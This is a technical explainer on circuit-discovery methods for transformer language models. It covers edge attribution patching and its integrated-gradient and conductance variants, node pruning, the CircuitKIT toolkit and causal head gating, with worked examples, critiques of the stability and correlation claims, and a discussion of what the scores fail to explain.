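A gradient describes only small changes. For example, the logit difference might rise steadily by 3 as a connection's value goes from 0 to 1, then stay flat. If the value is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching would lower the logit difference by 3, but EAP would estimate no effect because the curve is flat at 2.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this by blending the two prompts. Its version, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), moves the input vectors in small steps from the counterfactual prompt to the original and averages the gradients from each step. If the value in the example rises evenly, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.2, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 1.2 = −2.4. That is much closer to −3, and more steps would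 bring it closer. Blending also makes the KL divergence usable, since the blended inputs have non-zero gradients.

| Method | Cost per pair of prompts in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| ACDC | One forward pass per connection, about 32,500 in total |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all connections together |
| EAP-IG | About five times the cost of EAP with five steps |

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks, including ones on names, years, capital cities and subject-verb agreement. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's and often more so, though circuits based on real patching sometimes beat both. Both methods' circuits shared many heads and layers with the hand-traced ones, so overlap alone did not show which were faithful. A circuit can contain most of the right heads and still be unfaithful because it lacks one essential connection.

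A benchmark called MIB now compares such methods on a fixed set of tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of EAP-IG has the best average score on it, with other gradient-based methods close behind.

Someone has to prepare the data before any of these fast methods can run. Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of paired prompts that differ minimally, plus a measure, and they had to build or adapt the pairs for all six tasks. For the category task ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), they also dropped the prompts on which GPT-2 small did badly, which left 198.

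### Does the same procedure give the same circuit twice?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much EAP-IG's circuits depend on the particular prompts. They made 100 datasets by drawing from the original one with replacement, so each repeated some prompts and omitted others. They ran the whole procedure on each dataset and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

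The average was 0.561 across three tasks and three models. At that level, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. When the researchers generated new datasets of the same kind instead, the average rose to 0.790, or about 88 shared connections. New prompts therefore change the circuit noticeably, but resampling a limited dataset changes it most. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

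Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

Technical settings also mattered. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, some variants of the method returned almost entirely different circuits for the same task. The results for the Mary-and-John task are hard to interpret, however, because the circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model's predictions on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement between circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour is weak evidence about whether good circuits are stable.

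*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports that EAP and its variants give highly stable circuits across resamples. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, offers these methods and recommends EAP-IG by default. It scores whole heads and layers or individual neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared connections. This may explain part of the conflict between the two papers' results, because a head can stay in the circuit while its connections change.

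Different sets of connections can also perform the same task. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in a sequence. The runs produced different circuits that worked interchangeably, and in all but the smallest model a shared core retained at least 99% of their performance. The researchers suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

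### A more stable score

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method gives every gradient the same weight, as if the value on a connection changed evenly while the input moves from one prompt to the other. In a real network, the value may barely change for several steps and then jump.

Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the value actually moved during that step. This quantity is called conductance. If a is the value, M the measure, and the input moves from the counterfactual (step 0) to the original (step K), the two scores are:

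EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × the average of the gradients ∂M/∂a at steps 0 to K − 1

CEAP: the sum, over steps k = 0 to K − 1, of ∂M/∂a at step k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

With ever smaller steps, the CEAP score becomes the integral ∫ (∂M/∂a) da along the path.

In the earlier example, suppose the value now moves unevenly, from 0 to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2. The gradient is 3 at the start of the first four steps and 0 at the start of the last. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the value by the average gradient, which gives 2 × 2.4 = 4.8, but the true change is 3. The sign is positive because the input now moves towards the original prompt. CEAP multiplies the size of each step by the gradient at its start, which gives the true change, 3 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) + 0 × 1 = 3.

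Wu and colleagues prove a related property for the case where the output is the sum of several branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, CEAP always gives the first branch the larger score, while EAP-IG may not. Real models also combine branches in more complicated ways, so the proof supports using CEAP but doesn't guarantee that it will rank their branches correctly.

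To test stability, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. The two methods need about the same compute for the same number of steps, although Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues found sufficient.

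These comparisons kept each template separate because Wu and colleagues found that rewording a task can change its circuit. CEAP therefore makes the search more repeatable within a template but still requires a template.

### Learning which parts to keep

Another group of methods learns the whole circuit at once. Edge Pruning gives each connection an adjustable number, called a mask, and uses gradient descent to find a small set of connections that preserves the behaviour. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts masks on components instead, from entire attention and feed-forward blocks down to heads and single neurons. This takes far less memory, and the method ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using a single 40 GB graphics card.

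Each mask m lies between 0 and 1 and mixes a component's outputs on the two prompts:

output = m × original + (1 − m) × counterfactual

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first is the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's. The second penalises the circuit unless the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong answer's by a set margin, and the third penalises the number of components the circuit keeps. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

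Node pruning looks a lot like causal head gating, but it needs paired prompts. A mask of 0 gives a head the output it had on the counterfactual prompt, while a gate of 0 removes the head's output. Node pruning's objective also needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one, which head gating doesn't require.

Haider and colleagues avoid zeros because optimisation might assemble a new solution from the remaining parts instead of finding the one the model uses. An experiment by Conmy and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They applied an older mask-learning method to "reset" networks, which served as controls for the trained model. The method could find circuits in the reset networks too when it used zeros, and to some extent when it used counterfactual values.

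Counterfactual values don't remove the problem entirely. On the Mary-and-John task, Haider and colleagues removed 76% of GPT-2's heads, leaving about 34, and the circuit still chose the right name 96% of the time. Its logit difference was 5.0, compared with 3.6 for Edge Pruning's circuit, which kept more heads but followed the model's output distribution more closely. Wang and colleagues had measured 3.56 for the full model on their own prompts. The smaller circuit therefore seems to favour the right name more strongly than the model does, as might be expected of a circuit trained partly to separate the two names. The effect was larger for DiscoGP, a third method in the comparison, which reached a logit difference of 8.75 but had a KL divergence from the model of 6.69, about 14 times that of node pruning.

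### Getting the template from existing data

The need for paired prompts has mostly limited automated searches to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT tries to make these pairs easier to build. A user provides a table of data, such as questions with their answers, and writes a template whose slots refer to its columns. The software fills in the slots, builds the prompt pairs and checks that both prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens. For some public datasets, it can also identify the question and answer columns, so the user doesn't have to write a template. Seth and colleagues contrast CircuitKIT, which works with the user's own examples, with a parallel project that generates synthetic templates and uses them to produce new prompts.

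If a dataset has no counterfactuals, CircuitKIT can create them by swapping a name for another of the same type, replacing a word with a similar one, or reversing who did what to whom. Before the search starts, it checks, among other things, whether the model answers correctly often enough, whether the logit difference is large enough to be useful, and whether the answers are single tokens. It then rates the dataset green, yellow or red.

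This saves a lot of writing, but automatic swaps are cruder than the counterfactuals of Wang and colleagues. Replacing a name in a factual question may change the topic, difficulty and answer all at once, and a component that responds to any of these could get a high score. By default the software also discards pairs whose lengths don't match, so the circuit describes only the examples that had a counterfactual of the same length.

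Two of CircuitKIT's 13 algorithms, IBCircuit and CD-T, don't need counterfactuals, and CircuitKIT uses one of them when a dataset has none. IBCircuit learns masks that preserve performance on the original prompts while limiting how much information passes through. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model in a forward pass. These two algorithms come closest to the loss-based approach, but the user still has to specify a task.

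### What the scores leave unexplained

Even with all these tools, a person still has to decide which behaviour to study, whether the two prompts isolate it, which answers to compare and how large the circuit may be. The software then returns a scored list of components or connections.

In Bayat Makou and colleagues' step-by-step comparison of the manual and automated procedures, the automated one has no step for interpreting what the components do. CircuitKIT goes straight from testing a circuit to using it, for example to decide which parts of a model to prune or fine-tune. Such uses require knowing which parts matter, but not why they matter.

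An automated search can show that a connection matters without showing what information it carries, as the S-inhibition heads illustrate. The search could give the connection from head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 a high score, meaning that the answer changes when the connection carries its counterfactual value. But the score would be the same whether the connection carried the giver's name or the location of its earlier mention. Wang and colleagues could design the prompts that separated these two explanations only because they already had both in mind.

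## How can heads be scored from next-token loss alone?

In causal head gating (CHG), Nam and colleagues put an adjustable multiplier on every head and use gradient descent to find the settings at which the model best predicts a given set of texts. CHG doesn't need the pairs of prompts that automated searches still start from, or the wrong answer that most of them also compare with the right one.

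Researchers were switching heads off to study their effects before circuit tracing began. In 2019, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig) and *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues) removed heads from transformers to see how many the models needed. According to Nam and colleagues, this work found that a model can lose several heads, and sometimes most of them, with little effect on its performance. Voita's group also removed heads to check their interpretation of attention patterns. In a history of such interventions, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe a wider shift from looking at what heads attend to towards testing what they cause.

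Most of the pruning studies used small transformers that the researchers had trained themselves, or versions of BERT, an older model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Pruning only requires finding heads that can be removed, whether they are useless or harmful, while CHG is meant to tell the two apart.

### A gate on every head

A head computes attention weights and uses them to mix the values of earlier tokens. CHG multiplies this mix by a gate g between 0 and 1:

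Z = g × (attention weights × values)

The layer then places the results from all its heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix. This amounts to adding up one term per head, so each head's contribution to the residual stream shrinks in exact proportion to its gate:

attention output of a layer = g₁ × head 1 + g₂ × head 2 + … + g_H × head H

A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gate of 0 zero-ablates it, and a gate of 0.5 halves its output. The gate acts after the head has computed its attention weights, so it does not change where that head attends. It can change where later heads attend, because they read a residual stream that contains less of this head's output.

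Training changes only the gates, one per head, and leaves the model's own weights fixed. There are 512 gates for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 672 for each of the 3-billion models and 1,024 for the 8-billion model.

The fitting procedure needs prompts x with target texts y. It adjusts the gates G to minimise this quantity:

L(G) = −Σ ln P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(g)

The first sum, over the dataset, is the next-token loss on the target texts. The second, over the gates, is the regularisation term, which pushes every gate gently in one direction. The function σ⁻¹ is the inverse sigmoid, ln[g / (1 − g)], which is 0 for a gate of 0.5, about 2.9 for a gate of 0.95 and about −2.9 for a gate of 0.05. Nam and colleagues clip it to keep it finite as a gate approaches 0 or 1. The number λ sets the strength and direction of the push. If λ is positive, the total falls as gates open, which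 favours keeping heads, while a negative λ favours removing them.

### Why one fit is not enough

When λ is zero, gradient descent opens the gates of heads that help and closes the gates of heads that hurt. But if a head makes no difference to the loss, the gradient on its gate is zero, so a gate that was already near 1 stays there. A gate near 1 can therefore belong either to a head that the task needs or to one that has no effect on the loss.

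Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting in three stages:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0.
2. Starting from the result, fit again with a positive λ, which favours keeping heads. Call these gates G+.
3. Go back to the result of stage 1 and fit with a negative λ, which favours removing heads. Call these gates G−.

A head that the task needs stays open in both of the later fits, because closing it would raise the loss by more than it would lower the regularisation term. A harmful head stays closed in both, because opening it would raise the loss by more than it would lower that term. An idle head's gate doesn't affect the loss, so the regularisation term moves it to 1 in one fit and to 0 in the other.

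Stages 2 and 3 start from the same place because a model may have several sets of heads that could do the task. If the two fits began independently, they might converge on different sets, and a head could then be open in one and closed in the other without being idle.

A simplified case shows how large an effect must be to resist the push. Suppose that opening a head's gate from 0 to 1 lowers the loss per prompt by a total of s, in a straight line. In the removal fit, the gate settles where the pull of the loss equals the pull of the regularisation term:

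s = |λ| / [g(1 − g)]

If |λ| is 0.15, measured per prompt like s, then for a head with s = 3 the two pulls balance when g(1 − g) = 0.05. This gives a gate of about 0.95, so the head is kept. For a head with s = 0.5, g(1 − g) would have to be 0.3, but it is never more than 0.25, so the pulls can't balance and the gate slides towards 0. The cutoff is s = 4|λ|, which is 0.6 here.

"Irrelevant" heads include those that help or hurt a little, and λ sets how small the effect must be. A gate is a better indicator of whether a head clears the cutoff than of how large its effect is. In the same simplified case, making a head's effect ten times larger, to s = 30, raises its final gate only from 0.95 to 0.995.

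For s = 3, the equation has a second, unstable solution at a gate of about 0.05. A gate that starts below this value falls towards 0 even though the head is useful. The first fit guards against this by opening the useful head's gate before the pressure to remove the head begins.

### Three scores from two fits

Nam and colleagues turn the two gates into three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- facilitation = G−
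- interference = 1 − G+
- irrelevance = G+ × (1 − G−)

Facilitation is high if the head stays open under pressure to remove it. Interference is high if it stays closed under pressure to keep it. Irrelevance is high if the head gives way to the pressure both times. Here are the scores for three invented heads:

| Head | G+ | G− | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
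| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | Facilitating |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | Interfering |
| C | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.931 | Irrelevant |

The paper's running text includes a second formula for irrelevance, G− × (1 − G+). This must be a slip, because it gives the idle head, C, the lowest score of the three. C would get 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012, while A and B would both get 0.019.

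The error is visible when both formulas are written in terms of facilitation, which is G−, and interference, which is 1 − G+. The formula in the paper's table equals (1 − interference) × (1 − facilitation), which is high when the head neither facilitates nor interferes. The formula in the text equals facilitation × interference, which is high only when the head does both. The gate on such a head would have to stay open under pressure to remove the head and closed under pressure to keep it. Nam and colleagues do report that the two fits occasionally diverge, and suggest interactions between heads may be responsible.

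The second formula has one use. The three correct scores add up to 1 + G− × (1 − G+), so one can read them roughly as shares of a whole when this product is near zero. For head A the sum is 1.019.

Anyone who runs the published code could be misled in a similar way. The documentation for the PyPI package *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* uses the opposite sign for λ, so a positive value pushes gates towards 0. That is only a difference in convention, but the documentation's table of roles also swaps the patterns for interfering and irrelevant heads. It describes interfering heads as open in the fit that keeps heads and closed in the fit that removes them, and irrelevant heads as closed in both. The paper's table follows from the procedure, because a harmful head raises the loss whenever it is open, and the push to keep it is too weak to outweigh that.

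### Do the scores predict what happens when heads are removed?

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four models. Three were base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The fourth was an instruction-trained version of the 3-billion-parameter model. They used three datasets: OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics problems with worked solutions), the syntax tasks from BIG-Bench (a large collection of tests for language models), and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). They ran each combination of model and dataset with ten random seeds, for 120 runs in total.

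To check the scores, they ranked the heads by each score in turn. Starting from the gates in G+, they went down each ranking and compared the log-probability of the target text with the ranked heads' gates set to 1 and then to 0. If the roles are right, removing facilitating heads should lower the log-probability, removing irrelevant heads should leave it about the same, and removing interfering heads should raise it.

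All three predictions held. The gain from removing interfering heads stopped once none were left, as expected, because the ranking continues past the last high-scoring head.

A head's facilitation score comes from G−, where most of the other heads are off and can't compensate for it. In G+, most heads are on, including those that might act as backups. The log-probability still fell, so the top-ranked facilitating heads, at least as a group, do something that the remaining heads can't fully replace.

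Still, the check uses the same kind of ablation and the same measure as the fit. It shows that the effects of moderate changes to many gates at once predict well what happens when heads are switched fully on and off, which was not guaranteed. It can't reveal a problem with zeroing heads or with using the loss, because either would affect both the scores and the check. The baseline also differs from the ordinary model because G+ already has the interfering heads turned down.

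### Mathematics uses more of the heads

Nam and colleagues count a head as having a role if its score is at least 0.5. By that standard, the roles divide as follows:

| Dataset | Facilitating | Irrelevant | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% | 11.4% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 64.6% | 8.0% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% | 8.4% |

The last column is the share of heads not counted in the first two. It includes the interfering heads and heads with no clear role. For example, a head with a G+ of 0.7 and a G− of 0.4 scores 0.4, 0.3 and 0.42, so it has no clear role. The heads that fill each role vary between seeds, so these shares describe the model better than they describe any one head.

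Nam and colleagues interpret the contrast between mathematics and the other datasets as a difference in task complexity. Working through a problem in several steps should need more of the model than giving a short answer. They suggest that small, redundant circuits are enough for syntax and commonsense questions.

That is plausible, but target length could also produce some of the difference. The loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a long solution weighs more heavily against the regularisation term than a short answer. A head that lowers the loss by 0.005 on every token has a total effect of 0.005 on a one-token answer, far below the cutoff of 0.6 in the simplified case. On a 200-token solution, the same head has a total effect of 1.0 and counts as facilitating.

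This concern applies to the formula as printed. It would disappear if the software averaged the loss over tokens, or if λ grew with the length of the target. One could test it by fitting the gates on mathematics problems with only the final answer as the target and checking whether the share of facilitating heads drops. A drop could come from either the shorter target or the missing reasoning steps, so it would help to also fit the gates on targets that are as long as the full solutions but involve little reasoning, such as descriptive prose.

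### What does the 99.2% correlation compare?

Nam and colleagues also report that the distribution of roles is almost the same in all four models. They computed the correlation between the head scores of each of the six pairs of models, for each of three datasets and three scores. Across these 54 comparisons, the average correlation was 99.2% and the minimum was 94.92%.

This correlation can't show that the same heads do the same jobs in every model. A correlation needs pairs of values, and there is no natural way to pair each head of a 1,024-head model with one in a 512-head model. Only the two 3-billion-parameter models have the same arrangement of heads, so at most 9 of the 54 comparisons could match heads one to one.

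The correlations accompany curves that give the proportion of heads below each score, so they most likely compare those curves, or lists of scores sorted by size. Sorting discards the identity of the heads. Suppose two models have four heads each, with these facilitation scores:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model Y | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

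If we compare the two models' scores head by head, the correlation is −1, because the heads that matter in one model are exactly those that don't matter in the other. Sorting each model's scores by size before comparing them gives a correlation of 1, because the sorted lists are identical.

High correlations are also easy to get with sorted lists or cumulative curves, since both always rise. Correlation also ignores scale. Sorted scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 correlate perfectly with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, although the second model's scores are twice as high. The curves are better evidence than the 99.2% figure. They support the claim that a 1-billion and an 8-billion Llama model devote similar proportions of their heads to a given dataset. This finding is about models from one family, and Nam and colleagues describe two of those models as distilled from larger Llama models, meaning trained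 to imitate them.

### What dropping the template makes possible

The clearest advantage of next-token loss is that a researcher can study worked solutions of any length, because every token in a text has a loss. The model predicts each token from the question and the correct text before it, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates to improve those predictions together.

The problems can also vary freely, since they don't have to align with each other. The first example in the PyPI documentation combines "The capital of France is" with "2 + 2 equals" in one fit. Because the method has so few requirements for its data, someone could easily get a clean set of scores for a dataset that doesn't correspond to any one task.

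The user does have to decide which tokens count toward the loss. The package lets them mark the whole target for a writing task, or only the last token for a pattern-completion task. If the prompt contains solved examples, the documentation recommends counting only the target. Otherwise the scores would also reflect how well each head helps predict the examples.

CHG's other advantage is that it takes little compute, because it doesn't have to test components one by one. It adjusts at most 1,024 numbers, even in the 8-billion-parameter model, and one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them. Nam and colleagues say that a fit takes minutes. An example in the package makes 500 updates without regularisation and 500 for each regularised stage, and fits ten sets of gates together. However, CHG can use a lot of data. The example for mathematics problems uses 50,000 training prompts and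 holds back another 5,000 for validation.

Edge attribution patching also uses gradients and takes about as much compute as CHG, but it measures each gradient in the unmodified model, as if only one connection were going to change. CHG takes a new gradient after every update, when many gates have already moved. If two heads can each perform the same function, closing either one alone raises the loss only slightly, so both may seem unimportant in a one-off estimate. In CHG's removal fit, once one of them closes, the gradient on the other grows and keeps it open.

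### What does it mean to set a head to zero?

During training, every head always contributed something, and later layers learned to work with it. Suppose a head writes a value between 4.9 and 5.1 into some direction of the residual stream on every prompt. This value conveys almost nothing about the particular prompt, but later layers have adapted to a value of about 5, and setting it to 0 may disrupt them badly. If it does, the loss goes up, so the gate stays open and CHG classifies the head as facilitating.

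Replacing a head's output with its average instead of zeros can reverse a conclusion about that head. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the effect of different heads on one feature, a pattern in a model's internal activity that a separate tool had extracted. Replacing head 3 with zeros weakened the feature by 57%, which made this head look like the feature's main source, but replacing it with its average output strengthened the feature by 7%. Head 2 had almost no effect when replaced with zeros, but strengthened the feature by 14% when replaced with its average. The two methods agreed about a second feature, which fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6 either way. The post measured the strength of single features, not next-token loss, so we can't tell from its results how many CHG scores would change.

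This may affect CHG more than a study that ablates one head at a time. On the syntax data, only 25.6% of heads have a G− of at least 0.5, so the removal fit turns the rest more than halfway down at once. The remaining heads then receive a residual stream very unlike any in training. Gradient descent optimizes the gates for that state, and some heads may stay open because they compensate for the absence of others. The earlier experiments with masks in reset networks suggest the same risk.

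Still, zeros are sometimes the right choice. In a forum discussion, *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one participant argues that the correct ablation depends on the question, and that zeros suit the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Zeros are also right when the goal is to delete heads to make a model smaller, because a deleted head contributes nothing. In the example above, deleting the head with the constant output really would make the smaller model perform worse.

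The objection therefore applies more to the interpretation than to the scores. Calling a head "facilitating" means that the model predicts the text worse without the head's output, given the other gates. This doesn't show that the head handles task-specific information.

CHG could also work without zeros. A gate could blend a head's output with its average over the dataset:

output = g × head + (1 − g) × average

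This would still need no counterfactual prompts. The average would be cruder than in a template study, since varied texts have no matching positions and a single average would have to serve for all of them. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, instead replace a component's output with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. This separates the effect of losing the component's information from the effect of feeding the rest of the model a strange value. In their experiments on how models recall facts, this method identified the important components better than earlier methods. It would be easy to combine with CHG, which already minimises a loss by gradient descent, though each head would then need a vector of adjustable numbers as well as its gate.

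### What does a lower loss reward?

A model can lower its loss by getting better at any part of the target text, including parts that have little to do with what the researcher wants to study. With multiple-choice questions, it is possible to separate the two exactly. If the target is one of five letters and the right one is C, then:

−ln p(C) = −ln p(any of the five letters) − ln p(C, given that it is one of the letters)

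The first part is lower when the model gives more probability to letters as a group, and the second is lower when more of that probability goes to the correct letter. A head that only makes letters in general more likely lowers the first part. Its effect is like the general push towards names in the Mary-and-John example. CHG gives such a head credit even if the model still picks among the letters at random.

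Fitting CHG's gates to only the second part of the formula would cancel this push, as the logit difference does. But that requires listing the alternatives for every question, which is part of what CHG was meant to make unnecessary.

Worked solutions make the problem harder to see. A solution might have 200 tokens, of which 180 are ordinary words and typesetting code and 5 are the results of calculations. Suppose one head helps with the typesetting and lowers the loss on each of the 180 tokens by 0.02, for a total of 3.6. Another helps with the arithmetic and lowers the loss on each of the 5 results by 0.5, for a total of 2.5. In the simplified case from before, their facilitation scores would be 0.96 and 0.94. Most people would call only the second a mathematics head, but the scores would not identify it.

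Predicting a solution is also different from finding one. When the model predicts the tenth line, it already has nine correct lines, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes or choose an approach. A head that matters for choosing the approach affects only the few tokens that establish it, because after that the model can infer the approach from the text. CHG would credit this head only for those few tokens, even if the model could never solve the problem on its own without it.

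Counting only the final answer would bring the measure closer to the ability to do mathematics. However, if the prompt includes the worked steps, the last token may be easy to copy from them. If the steps are left out, the model has to produce the answer immediately, which is a different task from reasoning in steps.

### One gate for the whole text

Each head has one gate, shared across all positions and prompts, so the gate reflects the head's total effect across the dataset. A head that lowers the loss by 0.3 on each of ten tokens and raises it by 0.3 on each of ten others has a total effect of about zero. Its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed both times, so the head is scored as irrelevant, just like a head that never does anything.

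The same cancellation can occur between prompts. If a dataset mixes algebra with geometry, a head might help with one and hurt with the other. Fitting the gates separately on each subject would reveal this, but a researcher would first have to suspect that the division mattered.

A CHG gate scales a head's output at every position and along every route at once, whereas path patching can target a single position and a single route. The gate therefore can't distinguish a head that directly makes the right answer more likely from one that only changes where a later head attends. Nam and colleagues accept this as the method's main limit, since it identifies which heads matter but not why or what they compute.

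Finally, CHG gates only the attention heads, and the feed-forward layers run as usual on the resulting residual stream. A head may score highly because a feed-forward layer turns its output into something useful, and a task that relies mostly on feed-forward layers could appear to need few components. Head scores alone would not show, for example, how much GPT-2 small's choice between two names depends on its first feed-forward layer. Adding one gate per feed-forward layer would take only 32 extra numbers in the 8-billion-parameter model, but each gate would cover thousands of neurons that may do unrelated things. One gate per neuron would raise the total to several hundred thousand and lose much of the simplicity that makes the method quick to fit.

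## Does a head keep its role when other heads change?

Most heads don't keep their role, at least by the measure of causal head gating (CHG). Nam and colleagues ran each fit ten times, changing only the random seed. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitation or interference in at least one run. Far fewer had the same role in all ten. The table gives the range across the four Llama models:

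| Dataset | Facilitating in every run | Facilitating in at least one run | Interfering in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% | 51.3–59.2% |
| Commonsense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% | 22.2–55.7% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% | 13.8–47.2% |

On the syntax data, an average of 25.6% of heads facilitate in any one run. If these were always the same heads, both of the facilitating columns would show about 25.6%. If they were random in each run, a head would have a 95% chance of facilitating at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.744¹⁰), and almost no head would facilitate in all ten. The syntax results are closer to the random case. In mathematics, random selection would leave about 0.2% of heads facilitating in every run. The actual figure is 18% to 38%, which suggests that a core of heads keeps its role.

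Nam and colleagues interpret this as evidence of more rigid circuitry for mathematics. Target length could again explain part of the difference. If longer solutions put more heads well above the cutoff, fewer will fall below it in at least one run. Requiring a head to facilitate in all ten runs is also strict, since a head that facilitates in 90% of runs has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row.

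### Several working sets, or an unstable fit?

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, with little overlap, that are each sufficient for the task. Each run would then select one of these sets. But the runs could also differ because the fit is unstable. Many settings of the gates may give nearly the same loss, or training may stop before the gates have settled. In either case, the differences between runs would be weak evidence of how the model works.

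The variation between seeds fits both explanations, but further experiments could separate them:

- Round each run's gates to 0 or 1 and measure the loss on new text with only the open heads. If sets with little overlap all perform well, the model really does have several sufficient sets. If some perform much worse than others, those fits failed.
- Train the gates for longer. If the runs then agree, the earlier differences came from stopping too soon.
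- Check which heads replace each other. If two heads are substitutes, a run that keeps one should tend to drop the other, whereas random noise would produce no such pattern. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 523,776 pairs of heads, so ten runs are too few to search them all, but a researcher could ablate promising pairs together.

The interference scores are harder to explain with substitutes alone, because a spare head should look irrelevant rather than harmful when the model doesn't need it. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, 67.9% of heads facilitate in at least one syntax run and 51.3% interfere in at least one, so at least 19.2% must do both.

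Some heads may really change from helpful to harmful. For example, a head that lowers the model's confidence in its top answer reduces the loss when other heads make the model overconfident, but raises it when those heads are off. The same scores could also come from stopping the fit too early. If the first stage of CHG closes an idle head's gate by chance and the later stage doesn't run long enough to reopen it, CHG will score the head as interfering.

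### Two heads, either of which is enough

Suppose heads A and B can each supply the answer on their own. The model's loss depends on which of them are on:

| Heads on | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.1 |
| Neither | 3.1 |

Ablating heads A and B together raises the loss by 3.0, but ablating either one alone doesn't change it. Someone who tested the heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither does anything.

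CHG's removal fit does better, because when one gate closes, the other stays open. But the loss doesn't determine which gate stays open, so small differences in the starting values or the order of the examples can make A facilitating and B irrelevant in one run and reverse the roles in another. If both outcomes are equally likely, each head would facilitate in about half the runs, and the chance that A does so in all of ten runs is 1 in 1,024. Each fit works as intended, but a single run misses one of the two heads.

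### Necessary, sufficient, or part of a sufficient set

The example separates three properties that the phrase "this head matters" can refer to.

A head is **necessary** if removing it damages the behaviour while all the other heads still work. Neither A nor B is necessary. A set of heads is **sufficient** if removing every head outside the set leaves the behaviour intact. A alone is sufficient, and so is B alone. A head **takes part in a sufficient set** if it belongs to one that would stop being sufficient without it, as both A and B do. Without that last condition, every idle head would qualify, because adding one to A gives another sufficient set.

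If adding heads never hurts performance, a head is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. In models where some heads interfere, adding heads can hurt, so this equivalence is only approximate.

Most of the measurements described so far test one of these properties:

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablating or patching one head in the full model | Whether the head is necessary |
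| Restoring one head's original output on a counterfactual prompt | Whether the head is sufficient to bring the behaviour back |
| Faithfulness of a circuit | Whether the set is sufficient |
| Minimality as Wang and colleagues define it | Whether the head matters once some other heads are gone, and so takes part in some sufficient set |
| Facilitation in one CHG run | Whether the head belongs to the sufficient set that this run found |
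| Highest facilitation over several CHG runs | Whether the head belongs to any of the sets found |
| Lowest facilitation over several CHG runs | Whether the head belongs to all of the sets found |

Nam and colleagues use a head's highest score over 10 or 20 runs to judge whether it participates in any sufficient circuit. The maximum suits this question, but it can only rise as runs are added, so noisy scores will eventually make many heads look important. The lowest score comes closest to showing whether a head is necessary, but it can still overstate necessity because ten runs may miss a sufficient circuit that doesn't include the head.

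The direction of patching also matters. When either head A or head B is enough to produce the answer, ablating them one at a time reveals neither, but restoring either one on a counterfactual prompt brings the answer back. If the model needed both heads, ablating either would destroy the behaviour, and restoring only one would not bring it back.

### Backup heads in the indirect object circuit

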